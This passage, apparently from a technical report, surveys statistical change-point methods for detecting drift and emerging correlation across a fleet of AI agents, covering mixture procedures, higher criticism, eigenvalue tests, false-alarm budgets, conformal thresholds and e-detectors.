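Xie and Siegmund's mixture procedure accumulates evidence over time and reduces the influence of agents that appear unaffected. It assumes that each agent has a probability p0 of being affected, and considers every recent date on which the change might have happened. For each date, it adds up agent n's scores since then and divides by the square root of the number of readings. The result, U(n), has a standard deviation of one, and the procedure replaces negative values with zero. The statistic for that date is

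the sum over all agents of log(1 − p0 + p0 exp(U(n)²/2)).

The alarm fires when the highest value over all candidate dates exceeds a threshold. The term exp(U²/2) is the likelihood ratio for the positive shift that best fits the agent's data, so the operator does not have to specify the size of the shift.

If p0 = 1, an agent with U = 1 contributes 0.5 and an agent with U = 3 contributes 4.5, nine times as much. If p0 = 0.1, they contribute 0.06 and 2.3, and the ratio rises to about 36. A small p0 thus greatly reduces the contribution of ordinary fluctuations in the many agents that have not shifted.

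Chan keeps this structure but changes the weights. The number of in-control agents above any level varies by chance, so a small enough excess of high scores is undetectable. Chan works out the smallest excess that stands out at each level and uses the likelihood ratio for that borderline case, which gives each agent the score

log[1 + p0(0.83 exp(U²/4) − 1)].

On theoretical grounds, the recommended p0 is near 1/√N, or somewhat larger when the required average run length is very long, so the operator does not need to guess the true fraction.

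Chan proves that this procedure has the shortest possible delay in the limit of many streams, and that the delay follows one of three patterns depending on how many streams shift. For 10,000 streams and an average run length of 5,000, the formulas give dividing lines at roughly 290 and 9 shifted streams. With more than 290, detection is almost immediate. Between 9 and 290, the delay grows with the logarithm of the fleet size, and the constant comes from the detection boundary. With fewer than nine, the delay is roughly inversely proportional to the number of shifted streams. Chan's simulated delays fit these patterns: 1.0 reading when 1,000 streams shift by one standard deviation, 4.5 for 100 streams, 13.3 for ten and 37.7 for one.

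Many measurements of agents are not normally distributed. Refusals, for example, may be so rare that most daily counts are zero. *Optimal Sequential Detection by Sparsity Likelihood* (Huang, 2023) uses a score that depends only on p-values, which the operator can calculate from any known distribution. The score adds two terms for each agent. One grows roughly like 1/√p and responds to moderately small p-values, and the other grows almost like 1/p and responds to extremely small ones. Huang tested it on 100 streams of rare events averaging 0.015 per reading. When the average rose twentyfold, to 0.3, in ten streams, the alarm took 5.3 readings. With such a large increase, the test shows that the method works on count data but not how well it detects slight drift.

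### Simulated detection delays

Gong, Kipnis and Xie (2024), in *Higher-Criticism for Sparse Multi-Stream Change-Point Detection*, adapt higher criticism to continuous monitoring. At every reading, the procedure converts the current value of each stream's CUSUM into a p-value and combines the p-values using higher criticism. They compare this with several competitors on 100 streams, setting every threshold to give an average run length of about 5,000. The table shows the average detection delay, in readings, after a shift of one standard deviation. The last row comes from Huang's simulation of the same setting.

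| Procedure | 1 stream shifted | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log p-values (Fisher) | 613.0 | 20.0 | 10.6 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Smallest p-value | 18.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Higher criticism | 16.3 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Xie and Siegmund, p0 = 0.1 | 30.1 | 9.3 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Chan, p0 = 0.1 | 25.7 | 9.7 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Huang | 25.9 | 9.7 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

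Higher criticism is fastest when five or fewer streams shift, and the mixture procedures are faster when ten or more do. But the comparison is probably biased towards higher criticism, because its CUSUMs, as Gong and colleagues define them, require the operator to know the size of the shift, while the mixture procedures estimate it from the data. The rule based on the smallest p-value has the same advantage. It takes 18.2 readings to detect a shift in one stream, whereas Xie and Siegmund's largest-statistic rule, which has to estimate the shift, takes 25.5.

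The three mixture-type procedures differ less in detection delay than the original papers suggest. Chan reports shorter delays than Xie and Siegmund for almost every number of shifted streams, but took the Xie and Siegmund figures from their paper, which seems to count one more reading per detection. When Gong and colleagues ran both procedures themselves, Chan's was clearly faster only for a single shifted stream. Huang's comparison reuses the same older figures.

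The choice of procedure matters more with 10,000 streams. When one stream shifts, higher criticism takes 25.8 readings to detect it, Chan's mixture procedure takes 37.3 and Xie and Siegmund's takes 64.5, while Fisher's sum raised no alarm within 1,000 readings. Higher criticism performs almost the same as the smallest p-value when ten or fewer streams shift. When 1,000 shift, higher criticism takes 3.5 readings and the two mixture procedures each take one.

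### When the fraction is unknown

A moderate error in p0 has little effect on the detection delay. In Xie and Siegmund's simulations with 100 streams, when 10 per cent of the streams shifted, setting p0 to 0.3 gave a delay of 6.5 readings, compared with 6.7 for the correct value of 0.1. When 30 per cent shifted, setting p0 to 0.1 gave a delay of 3.6 readings, compared with 3.2 for the correct value. They conclude that it is safer to set p0 too high than too low. Larger errors add more delay. When only one stream shifted, the delay was 52.3 readings with p0 = 1 and 31.6 with p0 = 0.1.

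An operator who doesn't know what fraction of the agents will shift can run two mixture procedures side by side, one with a small p0 and one with a large p0, and give each half of the false-alarm budget. Xie and Siegmund tested this on 400 streams, comparing a pair with p0 values of 0.02 and 0.33 against a single procedure with p0 = 0.1. The pair was faster in all six cases. When one stream shifted by 1.5, the pair took 17.8 readings to detect it and the single procedure took 23.3. When 160 streams shifted by 0.2, the delays were 12.3 and 14.4. When 40 streams shifted by 0.7, the case that best suits the single procedure, the pair took 6.4 readings and the single procedure 6.5. The pair is the best-supported default for a fleet of agents, although these tests all used independent, normally distributed streams.

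A simpler alternative is to calculate Z and higher criticism at every check and split the budget between them. This covers both widespread and concentrated drift and needs only the current scores. If the operator also knows which agents share a tool or prompt, it is worth reserving part of the budget for the pooled statistic for each of those groups.

### Finding the affected agents

An alarm from higher criticism also provides a list of agents that may have shifted. Gong and colleagues find the level at which the excess is greatest and flag every stream whose p-value is at or below it. A mixture procedure does not produce such a list directly, but the operator can rank the agents by their values of U.

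These lists can be unreliable when the shift is small. In the example with 50 agents shifted by 1.5, the expected excess is greatest near a score of 2.3. About 21 agents score above that level in a single check, but only about half of them have shifted, so the list also misses nearly 40 of the 50. An unrestricted subset scan catches more of the shifted agents but includes many that haven't shifted. Its best group contains about 285 agents, of which about 40 have shifted. Donoho and Jin's theory implies that this difficulty is partly unavoidable, because for some combinations of fraction and shift, a test can detect that some streams have changed but can't determine which.

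More readings solve the problem if the drift lasts. After nine readings, the value of U for each shifted agent centres on 4.5 instead of 1.5. A limit of 3 then picks out about 47 of the 50 shifted agents and about one unshifted agent.

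## Theory: agents that begin to move together while each looks normal

The methods so far look for agents whose means have shifted. Agents can also begin to fluctuate together while every mean and every variance stays the same. A simple model of this adds a common factor f(t), such as the day's mix of user requests, to each agent's own noise e(n,t):

z(n,t) = √ρ × f(t) + √(1−ρ) × e(n,t).

If f and e are independent and normal with variance one, each agent's score still has mean zero and variance ρ + (1−ρ) = 1, but the correlation between any two agents' scores rises from zero to ρ. With ρ = 0.05, the common factor accounts for only 5 per cent of each agent's variance.

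### Why per-agent monitors cannot detect it

Whether a per-agent monitor has raised an alarm by a given day depends only on that agent's scores up to that day. The common factor leaves the distribution of those scores exactly as it was, so the probability of an alarm by that day is the same as before. This is true at any threshold and after any waiting time, and it applies to a CUSUM as much as to a limit on single readings. The information is only in the joint distribution of the scores. (The argument does require each agent's pattern over time to stay the same. A factor that lasted several days would make each agent's successive scores more alike, and a per-agent monitor could look for that.)

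Running all 50 per-agent monitors side by side does not help much either. With limits of 3 and −3, the expected number of alarms is 0.135 a day whatever the correlation, but correlation makes days with an alarm rarer. About 12.6 per cent of days have at least one alarm if the agents are independent, compared with only 0.27 per cent if they are perfectly correlated, when all 50 alarms fire at once. An operator might notice that the alarms cluster, but a count of alarms across agents is already a fleet-level statistic.

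### The average correlation and the fleet average

The most direct fleet-level statistic is the average correlation over all pairs of agents. Over 200 readings, the measured correlation between two independent agents has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a true correlation of 0.05 in one pair is hard to distinguish from noise. Detecting it in 90 per cent of checks, with a false-alarm probability of 0.001, would take about 7,600 readings. But 50 agents form 1,225 pairs, and averaging over them reduces the standard deviation to 0.002. If every pair has a true correlation of 0.05, the expected average is about 25 of these smaller standard deviations above zero.

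The variance of the fleet average contains the same information and is easier to compute. Adding up N scores gives N variances of one and N(N−1) covariances of ρ, and dividing by N² gives

variance of the fleet average = (1 + (N−1)ρ) / N.

When the correlation ρ between each pair of agents rises from zero to 0.05, the variance of a 50-agent fleet's average rises from 0.02 to 0.069 times that of a single agent. If each agent escalates an average of 20 cases a day, with a standard deviation of 5, the fleet's daily total stays between about 930 and 1,070 on 95 per cent of days when ρ is zero, and between about 870 and 1,130 when ρ is 0.05. The operator can see this change from the daily totals alone.

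Multiplying by N gives the variance of the pooled statistic Z, which is 1 + (N−1)ρ. An alarm that triggers when the variance measured over 200 readings exceeds 1.34 has a false-alarm probability of 0.001 and detects a correlation of 0.011 in 90 per cent of checks. About 22 readings are enough to detect a correlation of 0.05.

Correlation also causes false alarms for a shared shift, because the alarm's threshold of 3.09 assumes independent agents. At ρ = 0.05, Z has a standard deviation of 1.86 and passes 3.09 on about 5 per cent of days instead of 0.1 per cent. The operator can tell the two causes apart by looking at several readings, because a shared shift moves Z consistently in one direction, while a common factor moves it up on some days and down on others. *Simultaneous Detection and Localization of Mean and Covariance Changes in High Dimensions* (2025) tests for both changes at once,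 but it uses a complete record and leaves streaming data to future work.

### The largest eigenvalue

Both of these statistics can miss correlation that involves only some agents, or that makes some agents rise when others fall. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between all pairs of agents, can detect both kinds. It is the greatest variance that a weighted sum of the scores can have when the squared weights add up to one. Z is one such sum, with every weight equal to 1/√N. When all pairs have the same positive correlation ρ, no other weights give a larger variance, so the largest eigenvalue equals the variance of Z, 1 + (N−1)ρ.

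The table gives typical values for 50 agents and 200 readings. In the last row, the agents form two halves, with a correlation of 0.05 within each half and −0.05 between them.

| Pattern | Average correlation | Variance of Z | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 0 | 1.00 | 2.2 |
| All agents, correlation 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.45 | 3.8 |
| Ten agents, correlation 0.2 | 0.007 | 1.36 | 3.2 |
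| Two opposing halves | −0.001 | 0.95 | 3.8 |

The first row shows the effect of searching over all possible weights. The true eigenvalues of an uncorrelated fleet all equal one, but the search finds a combination that happened to vary more than that in the sample. By the Marchenko–Pastur theorem, when N agents and T readings are both large and c = N/T is at most one, the measured eigenvalues of such a fleet lie between (1−√c)² and (1+√c)², the upper end being the noise edge (Baik and Silverstein, 2004, *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*). For 50 agents and 200 readings, c is 0.25, so the range is 0.25 to 2.25.

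A safe alarm threshold is higher than the noise edge, because the largest eigenvalue of uncorrelated data fluctuates around the edge according to the Tracy–Widom distribution. In this example, it exceeds the edge of 2.25 in roughly one check in six. Reducing the false-alarm probability to 0.001 requires a threshold of about 2.45.

Older tests derived for a fixed number of streams can miss their intended false-alarm rate even when readings seem plentiful. Dörnemann and Dette (2024) report this in *Eigenvalue Statistics for Change-Point Detection in Covariance Matrices* for c as small as 0.05, or 1,000 readings for 50 agents.

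### When a common factor stays inside the noise

A weak common factor has no effect on the largest measured eigenvalue in the limit of a large fleet and a long record. Baik and Silverstein show that a true eigenvalue ℓ separates from the noise only if it is greater than 1 + √c. If it is, the measured eigenvalue settles at

ℓ + cℓ/(ℓ−1),

and otherwise it settles at the noise edge. Mathematicians call this the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, who worked out the eigenvalue's fluctuations on both sides of it for complex-valued normal data.

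In the 50-agent example, the transition is at 1.5. Setting 1 + 49ρ equal to 1.5 gives ρ = 0.0102, so a common correlation above about 0.01 is detectable in principle. A correlation of 0.05 gives ℓ = 3.45 and, by the formula, a measured eigenvalue of 3.80. The critical correlation is roughly 1/√(NT), so doubling the number of agents lowers it about as much as doubling the number of readings.

The formulas are fairly accurate for fleets of this size. Baik and Silverstein simulated 100 streams and 200 readings with true eigenvalues of 3 and 4. The theory predicts measured values of 3.75 and 4.67. One sample of normally distributed data gave 3.55 and 4.66, and one sample of coin flips gave 3.62 and 4.71.

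Reliable detection requires a correlation above the critical value. With the limit at 2.45, a normal approximation suggests that the largest eigenvalue detects a common correlation in 90 per cent of checks only when ρ is a little under 0.03. The variance of Z reaches the same detection rate at ρ = 0.011, because its weights are fixed in advance and don't have to be searched for in the data. Even below the transition, at ρ = 0.005, it exceeds its own limit in about 22 per cent of checks. According to *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data* (2013), a test on the largest eigenvalue does no better than its false-alarm rate below the transition, while a likelihood-ratio test that uses all the eigenvalues does somewhat better. The transition is therefore a limit on the largest eigenvalue and not on every statistic, so an operator who expects the whole fleet to move together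 should also watch the variance of Z.

The operator can also detect one strong common factor with far fewer readings than agents. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) notes that accurate estimates of the correlations require at least as many readings as streams, but that requirement applies to estimating the whole matrix. For 1,000 agents and 200 readings, the noise edge rises to about 10.5, but the critical common correlation falls to about 0.002.

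### Which agents take part

The weights that produce the largest eigenvalue form the leading eigenvector, and they show which agents move together. Analysts have long used this eigenvector to study stock prices. In the one-factor model that *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* describes, it gives how strongly each stock follows the market. *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices* found a largest eigenvalue about 30 times the noise edge, with an eigenvector that corresponds to the market as a whole. A common factor that has just appeared in a fleet of agents will probably be far weaker, so the error in the weights matters more.

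Morales-Jimenez, Johnstone and colleagues (2018), in *Asymptotics of eigenstructure of sample correlation matrices for high-dimensional spiked models*, calculate this error for a correlated group among many independent streams. They measure the overlap between the true and the estimated eigenvector, which is one if they coincide and zero if they are unrelated. Above the transition, the squared overlap is

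(1 − c/(ℓ−1)²) × ℓ / (ℓ + cℓ/(ℓ−1)),

and below it the overlap is zero, so the weights then carry no information about who takes part.

For the ten agents with a correlation of 0.2, ℓ is 2.8 and the squared overlap is 0.81. Each of the ten has a weight of about 0.28, while the weights of the other 40 scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The operator could pick out nearly all of the group from these weights, whereas checks of the variance of Z would miss the change almost half the time. When all 50 agents share a correlation of 0.05, the weights are about 0.13, give or take 0.05. Nearly all have the same sign, which shows that the factor affects the whole fleet, but the differences between them are mostly noise.

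A smaller group needs a stronger correlation. Morales-Jimenez and colleagues give the critical value for a group of m streams as √c/(m−1), which is between 0.05 and 0.06 for ten agents out of 50.

### Autocorrelation and extreme readings

The noise edge of 2.25 applies when successive readings are independent, but an agent's readings often aren't. A backlog, for example, can keep an agent busy for several days. Two independent agents that both change slowly will often drift up or down together by chance, which looks like correlation. *A note on a Marčenko-Pastur type theorem for time series* (Yao, 2011) extends the theorem to independent streams with the same autocorrelation and gives an equation for calculating the new edge.

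Suppose each agent's daily score has a correlation of φ with its score the day before, and this correlation fades geometrically over longer gaps. With 50 agents and 200 readings, the noise edge rises to 2.46 for φ = 0.3, 2.89 for φ = 0.5 and 5.0 for φ = 0.8. At φ = 0.5, a fleet of unrelated agents would exceed the limit of 2.45 on nearly every check. At φ = 0.8, the edge exceeds 3.8, the value that a common correlation of 0.05 produces when readings are independent. The variance of Z is affected much less, and its limit rises only from 1.34 to about 1.45 at φ = 0.5. An operator can also model each agent's own pattern over time and compute correlations from the prediction errors, which removes most of the problem if the model is good.

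Extreme readings can also cause false alarms. Baik and Silverstein assume a finite fourth moment, which rules out distributions with very heavy tails. In a covariance matrix of baseline-standardised scores, a single reading of 20 standard deviations in a window of 200 readings adds 400/200 = 2 to that agent's variance. This raises the largest eigenvalue to at least about 3, even though no two agents have moved together. Restandardising each agent over the current window prevents this, but two agents whose rare bursts coincide will still appear correlated.

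### Detecting the change as it happens

A CUSUM can detect new correlation without waiting for 200 readings. *Sequential Subspace Changepoint Detection* (Xie, Xie and Moustakides, 2018) derives the best version for a known set of weights. For equal weights and a target correlation of 0.05, the CUSUM adds Z² − 1.74 each day, which averages −0.74 before the change and 1.71 after it. If the alarm threshold is set to give a false alarm after 1,000 readings on average, the usual approximation puts the detection delay at about 11 readings.

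If the weights are unknown, Xie and colleagues' Subspace-CUSUM estimates them from a sliding window, scoring each reading with the leading eigenvector of the w readings that follow it. Using later readings keeps the weights independent of the reading they score, but it delays every alarm by w readings. For a factor as strong as the one in the example, their condition requires w to be at least 29, so not knowing the weights more than triples the delay.

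*Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2025) extends the procedure to several common factors at once. The paper applies it to robotic swarms, which are similar to a fleet of AI agents. When a swarm splits, merges or changes formation, the correlations between the robots' positions and velocities change.

### Correlation that was there from the start

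Agents that share a model may be correlated throughout the baseline period, in which case the alarm should respond only to a change. The operator can compare the current variance of Z with its baseline value. If a common correlation doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, the variance rises from 3.45 to 5.9, a ratio of 1.71. The same increase from zero gives a ratio of 3.45, so existing correlation makes further correlation harder to detect. With 200 new readings and a false-alarm probability of 0.001, the operator detects the doubling in about 99 per cent of checks if the baseline variance is known exactly. If that variance is estimated from only 200 baseline readings, the rate falls to about 76 per cent.

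Xie and colleagues look for a new factor alongside an old one by projecting out the old one. When the old factor affects all agents equally, this means subtracting the fleet average from every agent's score at each reading. The largest eigenvalue of what remains responds to other factors, but not to any part of a new factor that overlaps with the old one. It also doesn't respond when the old factor strengthens, so the operator still has to watch the variance of Z.

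A more general method multiplies the new covariance matrix by the inverse of the baseline matrix. If nothing has changed, every eigenvalue of the true product equals one, whatever correlations the baseline contained. However, errors in estimating the baseline widen the range of eigenvalues that noise can produce. For 50 agents with 200 readings in each period, the formula in *A spectral approach for online covariance change point detection* (Bao, Cheong and colleagues, 2026) puts the noise edge at 4.9, compared with 2.25 for a known baseline. With 1,000 baseline readings, the edge is 2.6. *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application* (2015) proves that this product has its own transition. With 200 readings in each period, the variance of some weighted sum of the agents' readings has to rise by a factor of about 2.2 before the largest eigenvalue separates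 from the noise, so this method would miss the doubling from 0.05 to 0.10.

Bao and colleagues monitor functions of all the eigenvalues. They prove that the simplest function, the sum, cannot detect a change that leaves the average variance relative to the baseline the same, such as correlation appearing in a previously uncorrelated fleet. The sum of squares and a sum of logarithms can detect this correlation if it alters enough eigenvalues, but the detection delay grows with the square root of the length of the historical record instead of its logarithm. In their simulations of 100 unchanged streams, with a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and their simplest weighting, the sum of squares gave false alarms in 12 to 16 per cent of runs and the sum of logarithms in 4.5 to 9 per cent. Their simulated "correlation structure change" also doubles every stream's variance, so their detection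 results do not show how well the method detects correlation alone.

Autocorrelation and existing correlation between streams are hardest to handle together. *Online Change-Point Detection in High-Dimensional Covariance Structure with Application to Dynamic Networks* (2019) allows for dependence over time, but its conditions fail when all streams share a common correlation, which is the expected baseline for agents running on the same model.

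## Theory: how a false-alarm budget is set

Most of the thresholds so far use the same false-alarm budget, a probability of 0.001 per check. Whether this is strict depends on how often the operator checks. Daily checks produce one false alarm in nearly three years, while hourly checks produce one every six weeks. An operator usually cares about the number of false alarms in a month or a year, and has to convert that number into a limit on a statistic.

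### Converting between measures

If each check has a false-alarm probability of a, and the checks are independent, the average run length (ARL) is 1/a checks. The probability of at least one false alarm within m checks is

1 − (1 − a)^m, or approximately 1 − exp(−m/ARL).

When m equals the average run length, this probability is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. An average run length of one year therefore means a 63 per cent chance of a false alarm within the year. A few much longer runs raise the average to a year, with about 5 per cent of runs lasting more than three years. To reduce the chance of a false alarm within a year to 5 per cent, the operator needs an average run length of about 19.5 years.

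A CUSUM carries evidence from one reading to the next, so its checks are not independent. The approximation still works for many such rules. Xie and Siegmund show that when the threshold is high, the time to a false alarm under their rules is roughly exponential, so false alarms arrive at random.

A rule's average run length does not always show how likely an early false alarm is. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a rule that raises an alarm at the first reading with probability one half, and otherwise at the seventh. Its average run length is four readings, but half the time the false alarm comes immediately. A more practical example is a chart with a limit of 1.28 for the first reading and 2.36 for all later ones. Its average run length is 100, but the first reading gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. The chart detects an immediate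 shift of one standard deviation at the first reading 39 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a constant limit with the same average run length. Its worst-case average delay is slightly longer, at 11.5 readings instead of 10.8. An operator who has just installed a model update might prefer this chart, but could not identify it from the average run length alone.

The list of agents that follows an alarm needs a different measure, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of listed agents that have not drifted. In the earlier example with 50 shifted agents, this rate falls from about one half after one check to about 3 per cent after nine readings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard way to keep the rate at or below a chosen level q. It sorts the N p-values, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most qi/N, and lists the i agents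 with the smallest p-values. With 100 agents and q = 0.1, an agent can be listed alone only if its p-value is at most 0.001, but ten agents can be listed together if the tenth smallest p-value is at most 0.01.

A false discovery rate of 10 per cent can still allow many false alarms. When no agent has drifted, every agent the procedure lists is a false positive, so the rate equals the probability that it lists any agents at all. An operator who ran the procedure every hour with q = 0.1, and treated any non-empty list as an alarm, would get about 876 false alarms a year. It is safer to run the procedure only after a fleet-level alarm, to list the agents that may have drifted.

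### A hundred agents checked every hour

Hourly checks of 100 agents produce 876,000 readings a year. If the scores are independent and normal, and the operator looks only for increases, each in-control reading exceeds a limit of 3 with probability 0.00135. That gives about 1,180 false alarms a year, or more than three a day. To reduce this to one a year, the operator must raise the limit on each agent to 4.73. A single fleet statistic such as Z produces only 8,760 readings a year, so a limit of 3.69 is enough.

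With this budget, if all 100 agents shift by 0.5, Z detects the shift in about 90 per cent of hourly checks, while the per-agent limits take about 35 days on average to detect it.

The table converts several budgets for Z, again with hourly checks.

| Chance of a false alarm per check | Average run length | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Limit on Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 weeks | over 99.9% | 3.09 |
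| 1 in 8,760 | 1 year | 63% | 3.69 |
| 1 in 87,600 | 10 years | 9.5% | 4.24 |
| 1 in 171,000 | 19.5 years | 5% | 4.38 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer raises the limit by only about 0.55, because extreme values of a normal distribution are so rare. The increase would be larger with heavier-tailed data. More frequent checks also require a higher limit. A budget of one false alarm a year requires a limit of 2.78 with daily checks and 3.69 with hourly ones.

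### Dividing the budget

If only one of the 100 agents shifts, even by six standard deviations, Z will probably miss it. To cover this case, the operator can split the yearly budget equally between Z and the per-agent alarms. This raises the limit on Z from 3.69 to 3.86 and the per-agent limit from 4.73 to 4.87. An agent that shifts by six standard deviations then crosses its own limit in about 87 per cent of checks. Z detects a common shift of 0.5 standard deviations in about 87 per cent of checks, down from 90.

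The budget need not be split equally. If the operator mainly expects shared changes and gives Z 90 per cent of the budget, the limits are 3.71 for Z and about 5.2 for each agent.

Monitoring several fleet statistics at once uses up the false-alarm budget faster, because each can raise false alarms of its own. If the operator monitors Z, its variance, the largest eigenvalue and higher criticism, and allows each one false alarm a year, the total could reach four a year. The chance of at least one within the year would then rise from 63 per cent to as much as 98 per cent. Dividing a budget of one false alarm a year equally among the four statistics raises the limit on Z to 4.02 and lowers its detection rate for the common shift of 0.5 to about 84 per cent.

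Dividing the false-alarm budget equally between procedures keeps the total within the budget but leaves slightly more unused than necessary. Xie and Siegmund used a pair of mixture procedures on 400 streams and gave each a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm within 1,000 readings. By the Bonferroni inequality, the chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm in that time is at most the sum of the two chances, or 10 per cent. In simulations, the pair's average run length was somewhat longer than this bound implies, because the same noise tends to set off both procedures.

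### Formulas, simulation and shuffling

The limits above come from the normal distribution, but more complicated statistics need other ways to find a threshold. The quickest is an approximate formula that gives the average run length for any threshold. Xie and Siegmund derived one for their mixture procedure. With 100 streams, p0 = 0.1 and a threshold of 19.5, the formula gives an average run length of 5,000 readings, and their simulation gave 4,968. With p0 = 0.3 and a threshold of 31.2, the formula gives 5,001 and the simulation gave 5,504. Each simulation had 500 runs, so its standard error was about 4.5 per cent, and chance could account for part of the larger gap. The formula assumes independent, normally distributed scores with a known baseline.

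Monte Carlo simulation works for any statistic. The operator simulates many fleets without drift, records the time of the first alarm in each, and adjusts the threshold until the average time matches the target. The threshold is accurate only if the simulated noise reproduces any dependence between agents and over time. Simulation is also slow when the average run is long. Xie and Siegmund therefore sometimes stopped each run early, when only 5 or 10 per cent of runs had given an alarm, and used the exponential formula to calculate the average. This shortcut needs more runs, because precision depends on the number of false alarms simulated, but each run can be short.

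A permutation test uses the fleet's own data instead of simulated noise. To set a threshold for the largest eigenvalue, the operator shuffles the dates of each agent's scores separately. This keeps each agent's distribution but removes any correlation between agents, and repeating it shows how large the eigenvalue gets by chance. To set a threshold for a shared shift, the operator should instead shuffle whole days between the baseline and the recent window, keeping each day's scores together. Shuffling each agent separately would remove correlation that was there from the start and make the threshold for Z too low.

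Shuffling assumes that the days are interchangeable when nothing has changed. Autocorrelation breaks this assumption, but shuffling blocks of several days can preserve most of the autocorrelation. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a false-alarm probability of 0.001 requires at least 999 shuffles.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal calibration sets the threshold directly from the scores of past episodes in which nothing was wrong. An episode can be one task by one agent or one day of the whole fleet. With n normal episodes and a permitted false-alarm probability of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

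k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number.

*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) uses this rule to detect false data from pedestrian sensors. The rule requires exchangeability, meaning that the new episode and the past ones were equally likely to come in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most α, whatever the distribution of the scores.

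For a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, n must be at least 99. With exactly 99 episodes, the threshold is the highest score. With 98, k would still be 99, but there would be no 99th score to use. For one false alarm a year with hourly checks, the operator would need 8,759 normal hours, or about a year of history.

Even with enough episodes, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 episodes, the true false-alarm rate has about a 14 per cent chance of being above 2 per cent. With 999, that chance is below 1 per cent.

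The choice of episode also matters. Readings within one task usually depend on each other, so *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which monitors two-armed robots, takes the highest score in each run and requires only that whole runs be exchangeable. For a fleet-level alarm, 100 agents working on the same day count as one episode because they share that day's conditions. Setting a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per day therefore takes at least 99 days of fleet data.

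For a given false-alarm rate per check, more frequent checks produce more false alarms per day. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which covers attack detection in sensor data, calculates that its threshold would give about one false alarm every three hours with a reading every ten seconds. That is roughly one false alarm per 1,000 readings.

Exchangeability rarely holds for long. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates on familiar robot tasks and then monitors new ones, and it states that the assumption holds only approximately there. Seasonal changes and reworded prompts can also break it. To compensate, *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins* adjusts α according to how often alarms have occurred. A simple version raises the threshold after each alarm and lowers it slightly after each check without one, which keeps the long-run alarm rate on target even if the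 data change.

Like an adaptive baseline, the threshold can adjust to real drift instead of flagging it. As *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) points out, the alarm rate can stay exactly on target while a fault goes undetected, so an operator can't use that rate as evidence that the fleet is unchanged.

### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, guarantee an average run length without a full model of the in-control data or a stock of exchangeable episodes. Their method resembles a gambler who receives one dollar at each reading and bets that the fleet has changed. While the fleet is in control, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected wealth is never more than the number of dollars received. An e-detector is a quantity M that behaves like this wealth. It is never negative, and in control it satisfies

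E[M(τ)] ≤ E[τ]

for any rule τ that decides when to stop using only the data so far. If the alarm fires when M reaches 1,000, then M is at least 1,000 at that moment, so the expected time to the alarm must be at least 1,000 readings.

For a measurement x(t) between zero and one, whose in-control mean is at most m, one such quantity is

M(t) = (M(t−1) + 1) × (1 + λ(x(t)/m − 1)), starting from M(0) = 0,

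where λ, between zero and one, is the size of the bet. Let x be the share of a fleet's cases that agents escalate each day, with m = 0.2 and λ = 0.5. A day with a share of 0.3 multiplies the wealth by 1.25, and a day with a share of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.75. If the share rises to 0.3 at the start and stays there, M passes 1,000 on the 24th day. With λ = 0.9, it would do so on the 16th, but larger bets lose more when the share fluctuates. Shin and colleagues avoid having to choose by averaging over many values of λ.

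The guarantee requires only that the expected share, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 0.2 while the fleet is in control. The daily shares don't have to be normal, independent or identically distributed. Because x is measured for the whole fleet, the agents can also be correlated. But a backlog that raises the expected share above 0.2 for a week would violate this assumption, even if no agent had drifted.

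E-detectors also limit early false alarms. Ramdas proves that with a threshold of b, the probability of a false alarm within the first t readings is at most t/b. With hourly checks and a threshold of 8,760 (one year of checks), the chance of a false alarm in the first week is at most 1.9 per cent. A threshold equal to 20 years of checks limits the chance in the first year to 5 per cent. This is close to the 19.5 years calculated earlier, but does not require assuming that false alarms arrive at random.

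Several e-detectors can share one false-alarm budget because their average is also an e-detector, even when they depend on each other. An operator could average four such fleet statistics and keep the threshold at 1,000. If only one responded to a change, it would have to reach about 4,000, roughly the threshold it would have if the operator had split the budget equally among the four. If several responded, their values would add together, so each could be lower.

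These weak assumptions usually lead to a longer delay. For example, a CUSUM might be set up to detect an increase of 0.8 in one agent's normally distributed scores, with a required average run length of 1,000. A threshold calculated from the normal distribution gives a delay of about 15 readings. The general threshold, log 1,000, gives about 21 because it raises the true average run length to nearly 8,000. For this reason, Shin and colleagues recommend the version above, which adds up the bets from all starting dates. With the same threshold, it always raises an alarm at least as early as a CUSUM, which keeps only the best starting date.

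One simulation compared the e-detector with two other methods on yes-or-no data in which the rate of "yes" rose from 0.5 to 0.6. The required average run length was 500. An ideal CUSUM that knew the new rate and had an exact threshold had a worst average delay of 91.3 readings. A standard method that estimated the new rate, also with an exact threshold, had a worst average delay of 123.7. The e-detector's worst average delay was between these, although it used the general threshold and didn't know the new rate. The added delay can therefore be modest, at least for a single stream of independent data.

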